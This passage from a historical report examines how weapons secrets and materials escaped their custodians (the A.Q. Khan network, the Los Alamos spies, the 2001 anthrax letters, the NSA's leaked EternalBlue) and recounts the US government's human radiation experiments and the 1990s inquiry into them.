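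Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine and the United States. In June 2026 its Defense Ministry said newly declassified American documents supported its claims about laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories study these diseases too, so the map does not show that anyone was making weapons.

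The death of Daria Shipilova, a young plague researcher in Irkutsk, revived interest in the Soviet program in October 2026. Her institute belongs to a network that has long tracked and contained plague across Russia. The network also supported the Soviet weapons program, according to Young's *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (2026). Pro-government news sites reported that she had died of pneumonic plague and then deleted the reports, according to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026). Russia's health agency said tests had found none of the pathogens she worked with. The Daily Herald's *Moscow's secrecy about a suspected plague case follows a pattern* (2026) reported that the World Health Organization had asked Russia for more information, including about media reports that a second employee was ill. None of this is evidence that Shipilova was working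 on weapons.

On October 7 the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, linked her death to "Soviet files" about the weapons cover-up. The National Security Archive's *Archive in the News* lists the article as press coverage of the archive's work. The files were probably not new. The archive's *Russia Programs Project Postings* shows no release about biological weapons between April 2024 and the end of August 2026, and the archive had put Hoffman's Kremlin papers online in May 2010.

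## Insiders and spies: the A.Q. Khan network and other losses of secrets

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek were insiders whose defections probably made the world safer. But other people with similar access have taken bomb designs, germs and perhaps software.

To steal weapons secrets or materials, an insider needs access, which usually comes with the job, and a recipient, who may pay nothing and rely on the insider's beliefs instead. The insider also needs a way to get the goods out, which is easy for a memorized drawing and hard for a ton of metal. Finally, supervision has to be weak enough that nobody notices the theft or nobody acts on a warning. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had all four as a junior employee in the Netherlands and again later as head of a weapons laboratory in Pakistan.

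### A translator in the Netherlands

Gas centrifuges are an efficient way to enrich uranium for a bomb. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed them jointly through URENCO, a company that made fuel for power stations. In 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for URENCO.

*Part 1* (2021), the first post in a series on Khan's career, summarizes a British government file on what happened next. Khan's clearance did not entitle him to see URENCO's secret documents, and all three governments were supposed to approve any outsider's access to them. He worked on them anyway, because of what the file treats as a misunderstanding. He spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge and took documents home, where his wife helped translate them. He also spent several days in a sensitive part of the URENCO site known as the "brain box", where people saw him with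 a writing pad.

The file contains no sign that Khan took the job to spy. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and later that year he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help. The Dutch had not reviewed his position after the Indian test, although the test gave Pakistan an obvious reason to want what he knew. Their vetting was meant to protect official secrets, not to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so repeating it might not have revealed the danger.

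Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, twice telephoned the parent company anonymously in 1975 about a foreign colleague, according to *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), the Dutch Interior Ministry's inquiry into how the authorities had treated Veerman. He saw no sign that anyone acted on the calls, but Khan was moved off centrifuge work that year because of security concerns. Khan left for Pakistan in December. In September 1976, Veerman told managers and an officer of the Dutch security service that Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings and had repeatedly offered him a free ticket to Pakistan.

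In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO a letter in which Khan asked for more photographs of secret material. Veerman later told the security service that a director had said it would be better to burn the letter. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The national ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not a direct result of his talking to the security service. The Dutch whistleblower authority concluded in 2020 that his warnings had probably played a part. Both findings could be right, because he had also embarrassed his employer.

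Some of Veerman's story is harder to confirm. He estimated that the security service and police had questioned him about 30 times, but the ministry found records of only three interviews with the service and one with the police. It could not consult the criminal file on Khan, which had disappeared by 2005. Archive inspectors thought court staff had probably destroyed it under the normal rules.

The public learned of the affair in 1979, about four years after Khan had left. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that the Dutch government was deeply embarrassed and had begun an investigation, "albeit four years late". Pakistan meanwhile insisted that no such person existed. In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

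### The laboratory at Kahuta

Back in Pakistan, Khan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. In 1981 the military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, renamed the laboratory after Khan, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE.

The Pakistani state authorized and paid for Khan's purchases but left him great freedom in making them. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) reports that at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with him. He sometimes paid up to 50% above the market price, and Pakistani embassies in Europe sent material home in diplomatic bags. Many of the sales were legal. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments met the export controls in force at the time.

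Khan had relied on his supervisors in the Netherlands not to look too closely, but at Kahuta he was the senior supervisor, and his status as a national hero made it awkward to question him. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, argues that states find it hard to weigh an abstract idea of safety against an urgent need for speed and flexibility. Pakistan wanted a bomb quickly and gave Khan the independence to get one. He could then use his suppliers, bank accounts and shipping routes to move goods out of Pakistan as well as in.

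### Selling to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan was looking for customers by January 1984, when he offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official. Libya declined because it lacked the engineers, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which followed a long investigation by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In 1991 Libya bought drawings and some components, which it considered poor value. It returned in 1995 and by the early 2000s had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges and the equipment to run them. The network arranged for companies and workshops in 13 countries to make and ship the parts.

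In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya also received documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. It told inspectors that it had never worked from the documents, and the inspectors found no evidence that it had. But Libya's account of its purchases left out its meetings with Khan before 1995 until members of his network described them to inspectors in 2007.

Iran was an earlier customer. Malaysian police reported that B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's business partner in Dubai, sent two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran around 1994 or 1995. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. North Korea also received enrichment technology, around the time it was selling missiles to Pakistan.

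By 2002 Khan was running the network through associates in Dubai and had parts made at a factory in Malaysia. American and British intelligence officers tracked a shipment from the factory to the *BBC China*, a German-registered freighter bound for Libya. In October 2003 they had the ship diverted to Italy, with help from the German and Italian authorities. Libya, which had already been discussing its weapons with Britain and the United States, announced in December that it would give the weapons up.

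On February 4, 2004, Khan apologized on Pakistani television and accepted responsibility for the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, citing his service to the nation, but kept him under virtual house arrest, as the Sun Journal reported. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him, and he died in 2021.

### Rogue scientist, paid generals or state policy

Pakistan's official position was that Khan had acted without the state's knowledge. Clary broadly agrees. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he found no proof in his thesis that the state knew of the transfers, and argued that they carried too much danger and too little benefit for it. The money apparently went to Khan and his associates, who had accounts in Pakistan, Dubai, Switzerland and elsewhere. Fitzpatrick also treats the Libyan sales as almost entirely private business, beyond the state's control.

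If Musharraf's government really hadn't known about the Khan network, that would not make Pakistan a much better custodian. In an article for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Clary pointed out that this might be worse than if it had known, because everything needed for a nuclear weapon, including a warhead design, would have escaped state control.

James Lawler, a former CIA officer who worked against the network, said in ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025) that Khan had "certain Pakistani generals and leaders on his payroll", but that this did not amount to state policy. Lawler was in a position to know, although he named nobody in the published account and produced no documents.

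Khan told a different story about corruption, in which the money came from North Korea and he passed it on to Pakistani officers. He gave a journalist a letter, apparently written by a senior North Korean official in 1998, that mentioned a payment of $3 million to one officer and $500,000 and some jewelry to another. He also claimed the military had later approved his help to North Korea, according to Dawn's *Gen (retd) Karamat, Lt-Gen (retd) Zulfiqar deny charge* (2011). General Jehangir Karamat, the former army chief named as the main recipient, said the letter was untrue and that Khan was trying to shift the blame.

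Khan had a motive to do that. But Arms Control Wonk (2011), a specialist blog, judged that the letter appeared authentic, partly because some of its details contradicted Khan's recent excuses. A forger working for Khan would have had little reason to include those details. Even if the letter is genuine, it does not prove that the generals received the money, since Khan or the North Koreans could have lied about the payments.

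The letter also provides some evidence for state involvement. The National's *North Korea bribed Pakistani generals for nuclear bomb secrets says top scientist* quotes a passage in which the writer asks Khan to hand over documents and components to be flown back on a plane delivering missile parts. Pakistan's government was buying the missiles, so it is hard to believe that nobody in the military knew what the return flights carried, although a few officers could have known without telling the government.

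In December 2025 the National Security Archive (2025) published conversations between George W. Bush and Russian president Vladimir Putin. It had obtained them through a lawsuit after officials estimated that reviewing them would take about 12 years. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005), Bush says he has pressed Musharraf to share what Khan and his associates told their interrogators: "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming." Putin says investigators found uranium of Pakistani origin in Iranian centrifuges, and that Iran's cooperation with Pakistan continues.

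The transcript shows that the two presidents privately distrusted Pakistan's account, but not that they had proof of a state policy. Inspectors would expect to find traces of Pakistani uranium on used equipment from Khan's laboratory, whoever approved the sale. Neither of Bush's explanations shows whether Musharraf knew about the sales when they took place. The Tribune's *Pakistan's nuclear proliferation caused "nervous" fears for US, Russia* highlights Putin's description of Pakistan as "just a junta with nuclear weapons", but the remark comes from a 2001 meeting and isn't evidence about Khan's sales.

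The Pakistani state's likely role varied by customer. The state plainly organized the purchases for its own bomb, and the Libyan business was probably private. Some military involvement in the North Korean exchange seems likely, because of the missile trade. The Iranian sales are the hardest to judge. Pakistan could have settled more of this by letting outsiders interview Khan, but it declared the case closed. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) criticized that decision for leaving the role of state agencies unexamined.

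### Why Western agencies watched for so long

Western governments knew about Khan's purchasing long before they acted against his sales. In the late 1970s the United States and Britain ran a secret diplomatic campaign to stop Pakistan from buying sensitive equipment, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2011). Washington cut off economic and military aid in April 1979. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. Lawler thinks policymakers may have turned "a blind eye" to Pakistan's bomb for this reason.

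Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch minister responsible for URENCO in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another explanation in 2005, saying that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. In an interview quoted by Rediff, he recalled asking why nobody had acted after ten years of watching, and called the decision "very stupid indeed" in hindsight. Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* reported that the State Department declined to discuss the claim. It is plausible, but it shifts responsibility from Lubbers's own government to the Americans, and no published document confirms it.

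For much of this time the agencies took Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but did not imagine that he would start selling to others. "We were very slow," Lawler said. He also blames limited resources and says that stopping the spread of weapons became a priority only in the 1990s. Yet a former Pentagon official wrote in The Washington Times (2006) that his office had often asked the State Department in the 1990s to complain to Pakistan about Khan, and that the requests "repeatedly fell on deaf ears".

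The wait after 2000 was more deliberate. By early that year British intelligence knew that Khan was at the center of an international network, but British intelligence and the CIA delayed acting so they could identify more of his suppliers, banks and customers. Lawler says no more than ten officers at CIA headquarters worked on the case full time. They infiltrated the network, and the agency made sure that some of the equipment reaching secret weapons programs kept breaking.

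By waiting, the agencies learned enough to seize the *BBC China* cargo, confront Libya with it and close much of the network. An early arrest might have stopped one salesman while his partners carried on. But the network kept supplying Libya while the agencies watched. Libya received its weapon documents about two years after British intelligence understood what Khan was doing, and components for its large centrifuge order began arriving in quantity in December 2002.

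The earlier inaction probably did more harm. Iran and North Korea had obtained much of their technology before 2000, and they kept it. Arresting Khan in 1975 would not have taken away the knowledge he already had, but it would have deprived Pakistan of the man who ran its enrichment program. According to Fitzpatrick, only a few of the roughly 40 people publicly linked to the network were in prison by 2007.

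### The atomic spies at Los Alamos

Khan needed factories and ships to sell centrifuges. The spies at Los Alamos needed only a good memory and some paper.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and committed communist, joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 as part of a British team. The Americans relied on Britain's vetting of him. He worked on implosion, the even squeezing of a bomb's core, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who first approached the Soviets as a teenager, separately passed them information about implosion. David Greenglass, an army machinist, provided rougher sketches. Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

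Fuchs and Hall spied mainly out of conviction, so investigators would have learned very little by checking for debts or unexplained wealth. Their independent reports were also useful to Moscow because Soviet officials worried about planted information and could compare one spy's reports with the other's.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, using a close copy of the American design. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so espionage saved perhaps two or three years. Soviet scientists still had to find uranium, build reactors and make the design work, and they were capable of solving the remaining problems themselves.

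Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Hall never stood trial, because the main evidence against him came from Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers had deciphered, and the US government did not want to reveal this in court. It published the telegrams in 1995, about fifty years after the leak.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which US Army scientists had used for years to test vaccines.

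The FBI spent a long time investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist who turned out to be innocent. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million. By then investigators were concentrating on Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had helped the FBI analyze the powder. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

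Researchers found several rare genetic variants in the spores from the letters and looked for four of them in more than a thousand laboratory samples. Only eight samples contained all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask in Ivins's care. Other scientists had access to its material, so investigators used more conventional evidence to rule them out. They pointed to Ivins's unusual hours alone in the laboratory at night and to what they considered his attempts to mislead them.

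A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science in 2011. It accepted that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask, but said the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The same variants might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not explored this possibility thoroughly enough. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, so its report did not determine whether Ivins was guilty.

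The evidence that the attacker used material derived from a government program is fairly strong, but the case against Ivins was never tested at trial. An independent panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, accepted the FBI's conclusion. It found that his medical records contained enough warning signs to have barred him from working with anthrax, but the Army had not acted on them.

If Ivins was the attacker, he needed no buyer, and he probably found it easy to get the bacteria out of the lab. Bacteria multiply, so a thief could take a trace from a flask and grow more, and the Army might count every container and find nothing missing. This makes biological material harder to guard than plutonium, which a thief has to take in a measurable quantity.

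### The NSA's hacking tools

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, lost control of its hacking tools, which were even easier to copy. An anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. On April 14, 2017, the group released EternalBlue, a program that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers across a network without their users doing anything.

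Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it about the flaw. The agency had used the flaw for years without telling the company, because a patch would have cut off a valuable source of intelligence. This is a software version of the always/never dilemma. Keeping the weapon ready for use meant that if the NSA lost control of it, everyone with an unpatched Windows computer would be exposed.

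Many owners had not installed the patch when the WannaCry attack began on May 12. The attack locked files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, slowed the attack by registering a web address he found in its code. He did not know at first that this would stop it from spreading.

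NotPetya followed on June 27. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence launched it against Ukraine through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It quickly spread to companies in other countries, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue but also stole passwords from infected machines, so it could reach computers that had Microsoft's patch.

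Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. An insider is one possibility. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took home an enormous quantity of secret files over about twenty years, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019. Prosecutors never accused him of supplying the group. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers had been using versions of some of the tools before the group released them. Symantec thought the hackers might have captured them during an NSA attack. Better vetting would not have prevented that kind of loss, because using a hacking tool requires putting it on a target's computers.

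### What could be undone

Libya's equipment was the easiest loss to reverse. Once Libya agreed to cooperate, Britain and the United States dismantled and removed what remained of its program in 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Centrifuges are bulky, and inspectors could check deliveries against shipping and payment records. But removal depended on Libya's consent, and Iran and North Korea did not consent to it.

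The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was stored electronically. Blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon turned up on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. Officials who seized a computer still could not know who else had copies of its files. An IAEA official told The Independent that "the genie is out of the bottle," but added that the blueprint was not a complete design. Other experts noted that building a bomb would still take the resources of a state.

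A copied design is less dangerous if whoever has it cannot obtain enriched uranium or plutonium. That is why it mattered so much that most Soviet nuclear material stayed secure after the Soviet Union collapsed. The secrets from Los Alamos went to the Soviet government, which could make both materials. Imprisoning Fuchs did not set back Soviet scientists, who had already built their bomb.

After the anthrax attacks, health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics, and workers decontaminated the buildings. One large mail center in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. As in Sverdlovsk, the disease did not spread from person to person, which limited the damage. If the attacker had taken a contagious virus, cleaning the buildings and treating those exposed might not have been enough to stop it.

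Nobody could recall EternalBlue either, but it became less useful as people patched their computers. No similar fix makes a stolen bomb design less useful. Stolen model weights could be copied as easily as EternalBlue, and their original owner could not update or switch off the thief's copy.

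## Deliberate radiation exposure of US citizens and the reckoning of the 1990s

Vetting that may catch a spy does not protect people when the custodian itself decides to put them at risk. Between 1944 and 1974 the US government sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments that exposed people to radiation, according to *The Human Radiation Experiments* (1996). That report came from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in January 1994 to investigate the experiments. Most of the experiments used very low doses of radioactive tracer and probably hurt nobody. But the government also released radioactive material over towns and farms, and it left thousands of miners working in air that its own experts considered dangerous.

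These exposures resulted from different kinds of decisions. A doctor who injected a patient with plutonium had selected the patient individually. The planners of a bomb test chose a day and a wind direction, and the fallout reached whoever lived downwind. Nobody ordered miners to breathe radioactive gas, but officials knew they were breathing it and for years did not require ventilation.

Scientists measured the doses in rads or rems, which are about equal for most of the radiation involved. An American today receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from all sources. A whole-body dose of about 400 rem within a short time kills around half of people who go untreated.

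### Hospital patients

By 1945 many workers on the atomic bomb were handling plutonium, and their doctors had no reliable way to tell how much of it they had absorbed. The doctors could measure plutonium in urine and feces but didn't know what share of the total that represented. To find out, they injected hospital patients with known amounts and measured how much the patients excreted, as the Nuclear Museum explains. From 1945 to 1947 they injected 18 people with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium, by ACHRE's count, and none of the patients could expect any medical benefit.

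The first person injected with plutonium was Ebb Cade, a construction worker in the hospital at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after a car accident. He was in his early fifties and apparently healthy, and a doctor who said he had given the injection also said Cade had not consented. Elsewhere, doctors mostly chose patients they expected to die before the plutonium could cause cancer, but some of their diagnoses were wrong. Albert Stevens, in California, was diagnosed with terminal stomach cancer but actually had an ulcer, and he lived for another twenty years.

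The committee could not determine whether the plutonium had harmed anyone. The uranium injections at Rochester, New York, were more clearly dangerous, because they were meant to find the smallest dose that caused detectable damage. The sixth patient reportedly reached that dose. Between 1953 and 1957, a Boston hospital gave uranium to 11 more patients, including an unconscious man whom nobody ever identified.

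The polonium patients apparently volunteered after hearing about "the general problem". Patients in Chicago may have heard that the injection might help other people. Most of the others probably didn't know they were in an experiment that could not help them. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) followed up on survivors in 1973, its officials falsely told relatives and one patient's doctor that they were checking on past medical treatment.

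Three other studies became notorious in the 1990s:

- *Vanderbilt University, Tennessee, 1945–47.* Researchers gave about 800 pregnant women a drink containing radioactive iron, to learn how the body absorbs iron in pregnancy. Some of the women remembered being told that it was good for them or the baby. A follow-up in the 1960s found at least three fatal cancers among the exposed children and none in a comparison group of similar size. This was a nutrition study that the university ran with the state health department, and had little to do with weapons.
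- *The Fernald school, Massachusetts, 1946–53.* Scientists from MIT fed radioactive iron or calcium to 74 boys at a state institution for children labeled mentally disabled. The AEC and the Quaker Oats company helped pay for the work. The boys joined a "Science Club" that offered extra milk and outings, and letters to their parents did not mention radioactivity. The doses were low, and a state inquiry in 1994 found no significant effect on the boys' health.
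- *University of Cincinnati, 1960–71.* Doctors irradiated the whole or partial bodies of nearly 90 patients with advanced cancer, most of them poor and many of them Black. The Pentagon paid for data on how radiation would affect soldiers. Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records 1944-1994* lists psychological studies as part of the work. Doctors did not warn patients about nausea and vomiting, partly so that the warning wouldn't bring the symptoms on. The lead researcher, Eugene Saenger, maintained that the treatment was meant to relieve the cancer, but his own team conceded that it might have contributed to eight deaths.

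Cincinnati is the hardest to judge, because doctors elsewhere also used whole-body radiation against cancer. The plutonium injections had no such second purpose.

### Hanford, Nevada and the Marshall Islands

After the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium factories by detecting the gases they gave off. It practiced at Hanford, the American plutonium factory in Washington state. Hanford usually let its spent fuel cool for 90 days or more before dissolving it, so that the radioactive iodine could decay. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than a two-thousandth is left after 90 days. For the experiment, known as the Green Run because the fuel was "green", workers dissolved the fuel after 16 days, when a quarter of the iodine remained, and turned off the equipment that cleaned the exhaust.

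On the night of December 2–3, 1949, the stack released about 7,800 curies of iodine, roughly twice the predicted amount, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993). A later estimate is 11,000 curies. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released about 15 (National Park Service, 2023). The weather was bad for the test, and the cloud hung over the area for days, though nobody had warned the people living nearby. ACHRE reports that some plants had 400 times the radioactivity then considered safe for livestock in the long term.

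Herbert Parker, the manager of Hanford, called the Green Run's risk to personnel negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Scientists had not yet discovered that the main danger was to children who drank milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. The Green Run accounted for only about 1 percent of the iodine that Hanford released in the 1940s, and a large federally funded study, finished in 2002, found no link between people's iodine doses from Hanford and thyroid disease. The evidence doesn't support the National Park Service's claim that the Green Run caused lasting health problems for many people.

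The Green Run seems to have had little military benefit. ACHRE found that the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work never mention it. GAO documented 12 more planned releases at three sites between 1948 and 1952, and warned that there may have been others.

Far more people lived downwind of the Nevada Test Site, where the government set off about 100 bombs in the open air between 1951 and 1962. Planners preferred days when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, which often meant toward Utah. The AEC told residents that their best course was not to worry about fallout, but it gave film manufacturers advance information because fallout could ruin their film. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that Nevada fallout had given Americans an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads, and put the resulting thyroid cancers at between 11,300 and 212,000.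 Most thyroid cancers are treatable. The range is wide because the doses are so hard to reconstruct now.

The worst single exposure happened in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory the United States governed under a United Nations trusteeship. On March 1, 1954, a hydrogen bomb test called Bravo at Bikini Atoll was more than twice as powerful as expected. Fallout reached 239 islanders and 28 American servicemen, according to Farr, Hall and colleagues (1954). The 64 people on Rongelap received more than 100 rads, enough to burn their skin and make their hair fall out, before the Navy evacuated them two days later. Most of the young children among them later developed thyroid growths.

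In the 1970s a Micronesian politician, Ataji Balos, charged that the United States had "knowingly and consciously" allowed the exposure. The Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Staff Comments on Allegations of Congressman Balos* tried to answer him. ACHRE later found no evidence that research had been the motive, according to the Department of Energy's *Marshall Islands Program*. That finding does not excuse the planners, who had moved the people of Rongelap away for tests in 1946 but left them at home in 1954, even though forecasters had reported worsening winds the night before. The AEC also let the islanders return in 1957 to an atoll it knew was still contaminated, and its doctors studied them there for decades.

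### Uranium miners and soldiers

The AEC was the only buyer of American uranium, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in mines that existed because of it. Lung cancer had been killing uranium miners in Central Europe since the nineteenth century. ACHRE describes how much American officials knew:

- *1948.* Merril Eisenbud, a health specialist in the AEC's New York office, recommends that uranium contracts include health rules. The office already requires such rules for beryllium, another toxic bomb material. Headquarters takes uranium buying away from the New York office.
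- *1951.* The AEC and the Public Health Service agree that radon, a radioactive gas, is probably concentrated enough in the mines to injure miners, and that ventilation would help. Two scientists show that particles formed from radon stay in the lungs, which raises the estimated dose 76-fold.
- *1952.* The Public Health Service announces that it has found no evidence of harm. Few of the miners have been at work for more than five years, and lung cancer takes at least ten to appear.
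- *1959.* A pamphlet tells miners that radon might cause lung cancer, but not how likely this is.
- *1967.* The federal government finally sets an enforceable limit on radon.

Health officials needed permission to enter private mines, and they got it by agreeing not to alarm the miners. Duncan Holaday, who ran the study, said in 1983, "You knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing." By 1990, 410 of the roughly 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, compared with about 75 expected deaths.

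AEC lawyers argued that the law gave the agency no authority over safety in private mines, and the states did have most of the legal responsibility. But Colorado's governor complained that the federal government had held the states back by being reluctant to share information on radiation, and that the AEC paid too little for uranium for small mines to afford ventilation, according to TIME's *Uranium Miners' Cancer*. A Colorado official said in 1960 that a proposed limit would force 98 percent of mines to suspend work, so the threat to production may have been real. ACHRE found no record that officials had relied on that threat or on national security when they decided not to act. The AEC's beryllium rules suggest that it could have done much more. Beryllium made people ill quickly, and newspapers reported the deaths.

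More than 200,000 service members took part in open-air nuclear tests. In Nevada, troops crouched in trenches a few miles from the explosion and then advanced toward it. Commanders wanted to see how soldiers would behave and to convince them that the danger was manageable. Recorded doses were usually low, though many men had no personal radiation badge. A study of about 3,000 participants in one 1957 test found nine cases of leukemia where fewer than four were expected. A much larger study in 2000 found no significant increase in deaths among participants overall.

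### What the secrecy protected

In late 1946 a medical officer recommended declassifying a report on the Chicago injections because it contained no military secrets. The new civilian AEC refused. ACHRE found that one of the AEC's reviewers had warned in February 1947 that the report could lead to a "devastating lawsuit". On April 17 an AEC memorandum made it policy to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify such documents "secret", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

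That same month, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set rules for future experiments. A treatment had to offer some hope of benefit, and two doctors had to certify that the patient understood and agreed. In November he asked for "informed consent in writing". These were good rules for their time, but the AEC would declassify only earlier experiments that had met them, so the ones most likely to have wronged patients stayed secret. The public could not see the main plutonium report until 1971, although safety limits for plutonium workers depended on its data. The Defense Department also kept its 1953 rules for protecting experimental subjects top secret until 1975, according to the *Wilson Memorandum*.

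Some of the secrecy did serve national security. Revealing the purpose of the Green Run would have shown the Soviet Union how to hide its plants. Figures on radioactivity in Columbia River fish could have helped an enemy estimate Hanford's plutonium output, but managers also worried about how the public would react. Motives were also mixed at Dugway, the Army site in Utah where the Chemical Corps scattered radioactive dust and pellets in 65 tests of possible weapons between 1949 and 1952. Joseph Hamilton, a Berkeley scientist who chaired the safety panel, wanted to keep uranium prospectors with Geiger counters away from the site in case they discovered the program. He later proposed announcing the tests, but officials turned him down.

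The injections are a much clearer case of a cover-up. Directors at the AEC's own Argonne laboratory said in 1947 that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused to release them, and the explanations given in 1973 were false.

### Welsome, O'Leary and the Advisory Committee

Parts of the story came out long before anyone in power responded. In February 1986 the Energy Department gave activists 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years, and reporters and residents discovered the Green Run in them. Later that year congressional investigators described experiments on about 700 people, including the plutonium injections, but the disclosure had little effect.

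Government records identified the plutonium patients only by codes. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, came across a footnote about them in 1987 and spent six years working out who some of them were. CAL-3 was Elmer Allen, a railroad porter whose leg was amputated days after the injection. Her articles appeared in November 1993, naming five of the 18 patients and describing their families.

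Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had already started declassifying old nuclear records under her openness initiative. At a press conference that December, she disclosed 204 secret nuclear tests and said the plutonium experiments had appalled her. She then pressed for a full investigation and compensation. Reviewers later found weapons data in some declassified files, and in 1998 Congress ordered new checks that slowed the releases.

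Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the Advisory Committee. Its members and staff collected hundreds of thousands of pages, held public hearings and interviewed researchers. They could not investigate thousands of experiments one by one, so they studied selected cases in depth. They asked whether each had violated basic moral principles, the government's own policies or the professional standards of its time.

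The 925-page report came out in October 1995 (AIP 1995). It judged the plutonium and Rochester uranium injections unethical, and found that miners had died because the government did too little to ventilate the mines. It also stated that the physical harm from radiation was probably less than the damage done by secrecy and later dishonesty. That may be true of the Green Run and the tracer studies, but it is hard to accept for the miners, among whom lung cancer caused more than 300 excess deaths.

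The state of the records limited what the committee could establish. The Department of Energy had about 3.2 million cubic feet of records in dozens of locations, many of which had poor catalogs or none. Often, no document showed what a patient had been told.

Clinton apologized on October 3, 1995, but most Americans probably missed the apology because a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson the same day. In 1996 the government paid $4.8 million to the families of 12 people who had received injections.

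### Was the committee too lenient?

According to the Department of Energy, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found no experimental subjects who needed notification and medical follow-up to protect their health. This was a medical judgment, but it also meant that many people would never learn what doctors had done to them.

Defenders of the doctors argue that researchers in the 1940s routinely experimented on patients without asking. The committee agreed that this was common, and a 1946 letter about the California injections called them normal practice at the hospital. David Egilman, a physician who had investigated the experiments, rejected this defense. In Deseret News' *1950 memo said N-experiments were Nazi-like* (1993), he cited a memo in which Hamilton, who had also run the California injections, warned that some human research would have "a little of the Buchenwald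 touch". Egilman later accused the committee of avoiding the question of who was responsible.

Hamilton's memo is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was discussing proposed experiments and wrote it in 1950, after the trials of Nazi doctors had made people more aware of consent. Still, the medical norms of 1945 can't excuse everything. Allen received his plutonium in July 1947, three months after Carroll Wilson issued his rules. Two doctors certified that Allen had agreed to an experiment, but he probably never learned that it could not help him. Officials also lied to families in 1973, and the medical norms of the 1940s do not excuse that.

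The committee did say that the agencies, officials and doctors responsible for the injections were accountable for the wrongs. Egilman is right that this had few consequences, because many of the people involved, including Hamilton, had died long before.

### Compensation from 1990 to 2026

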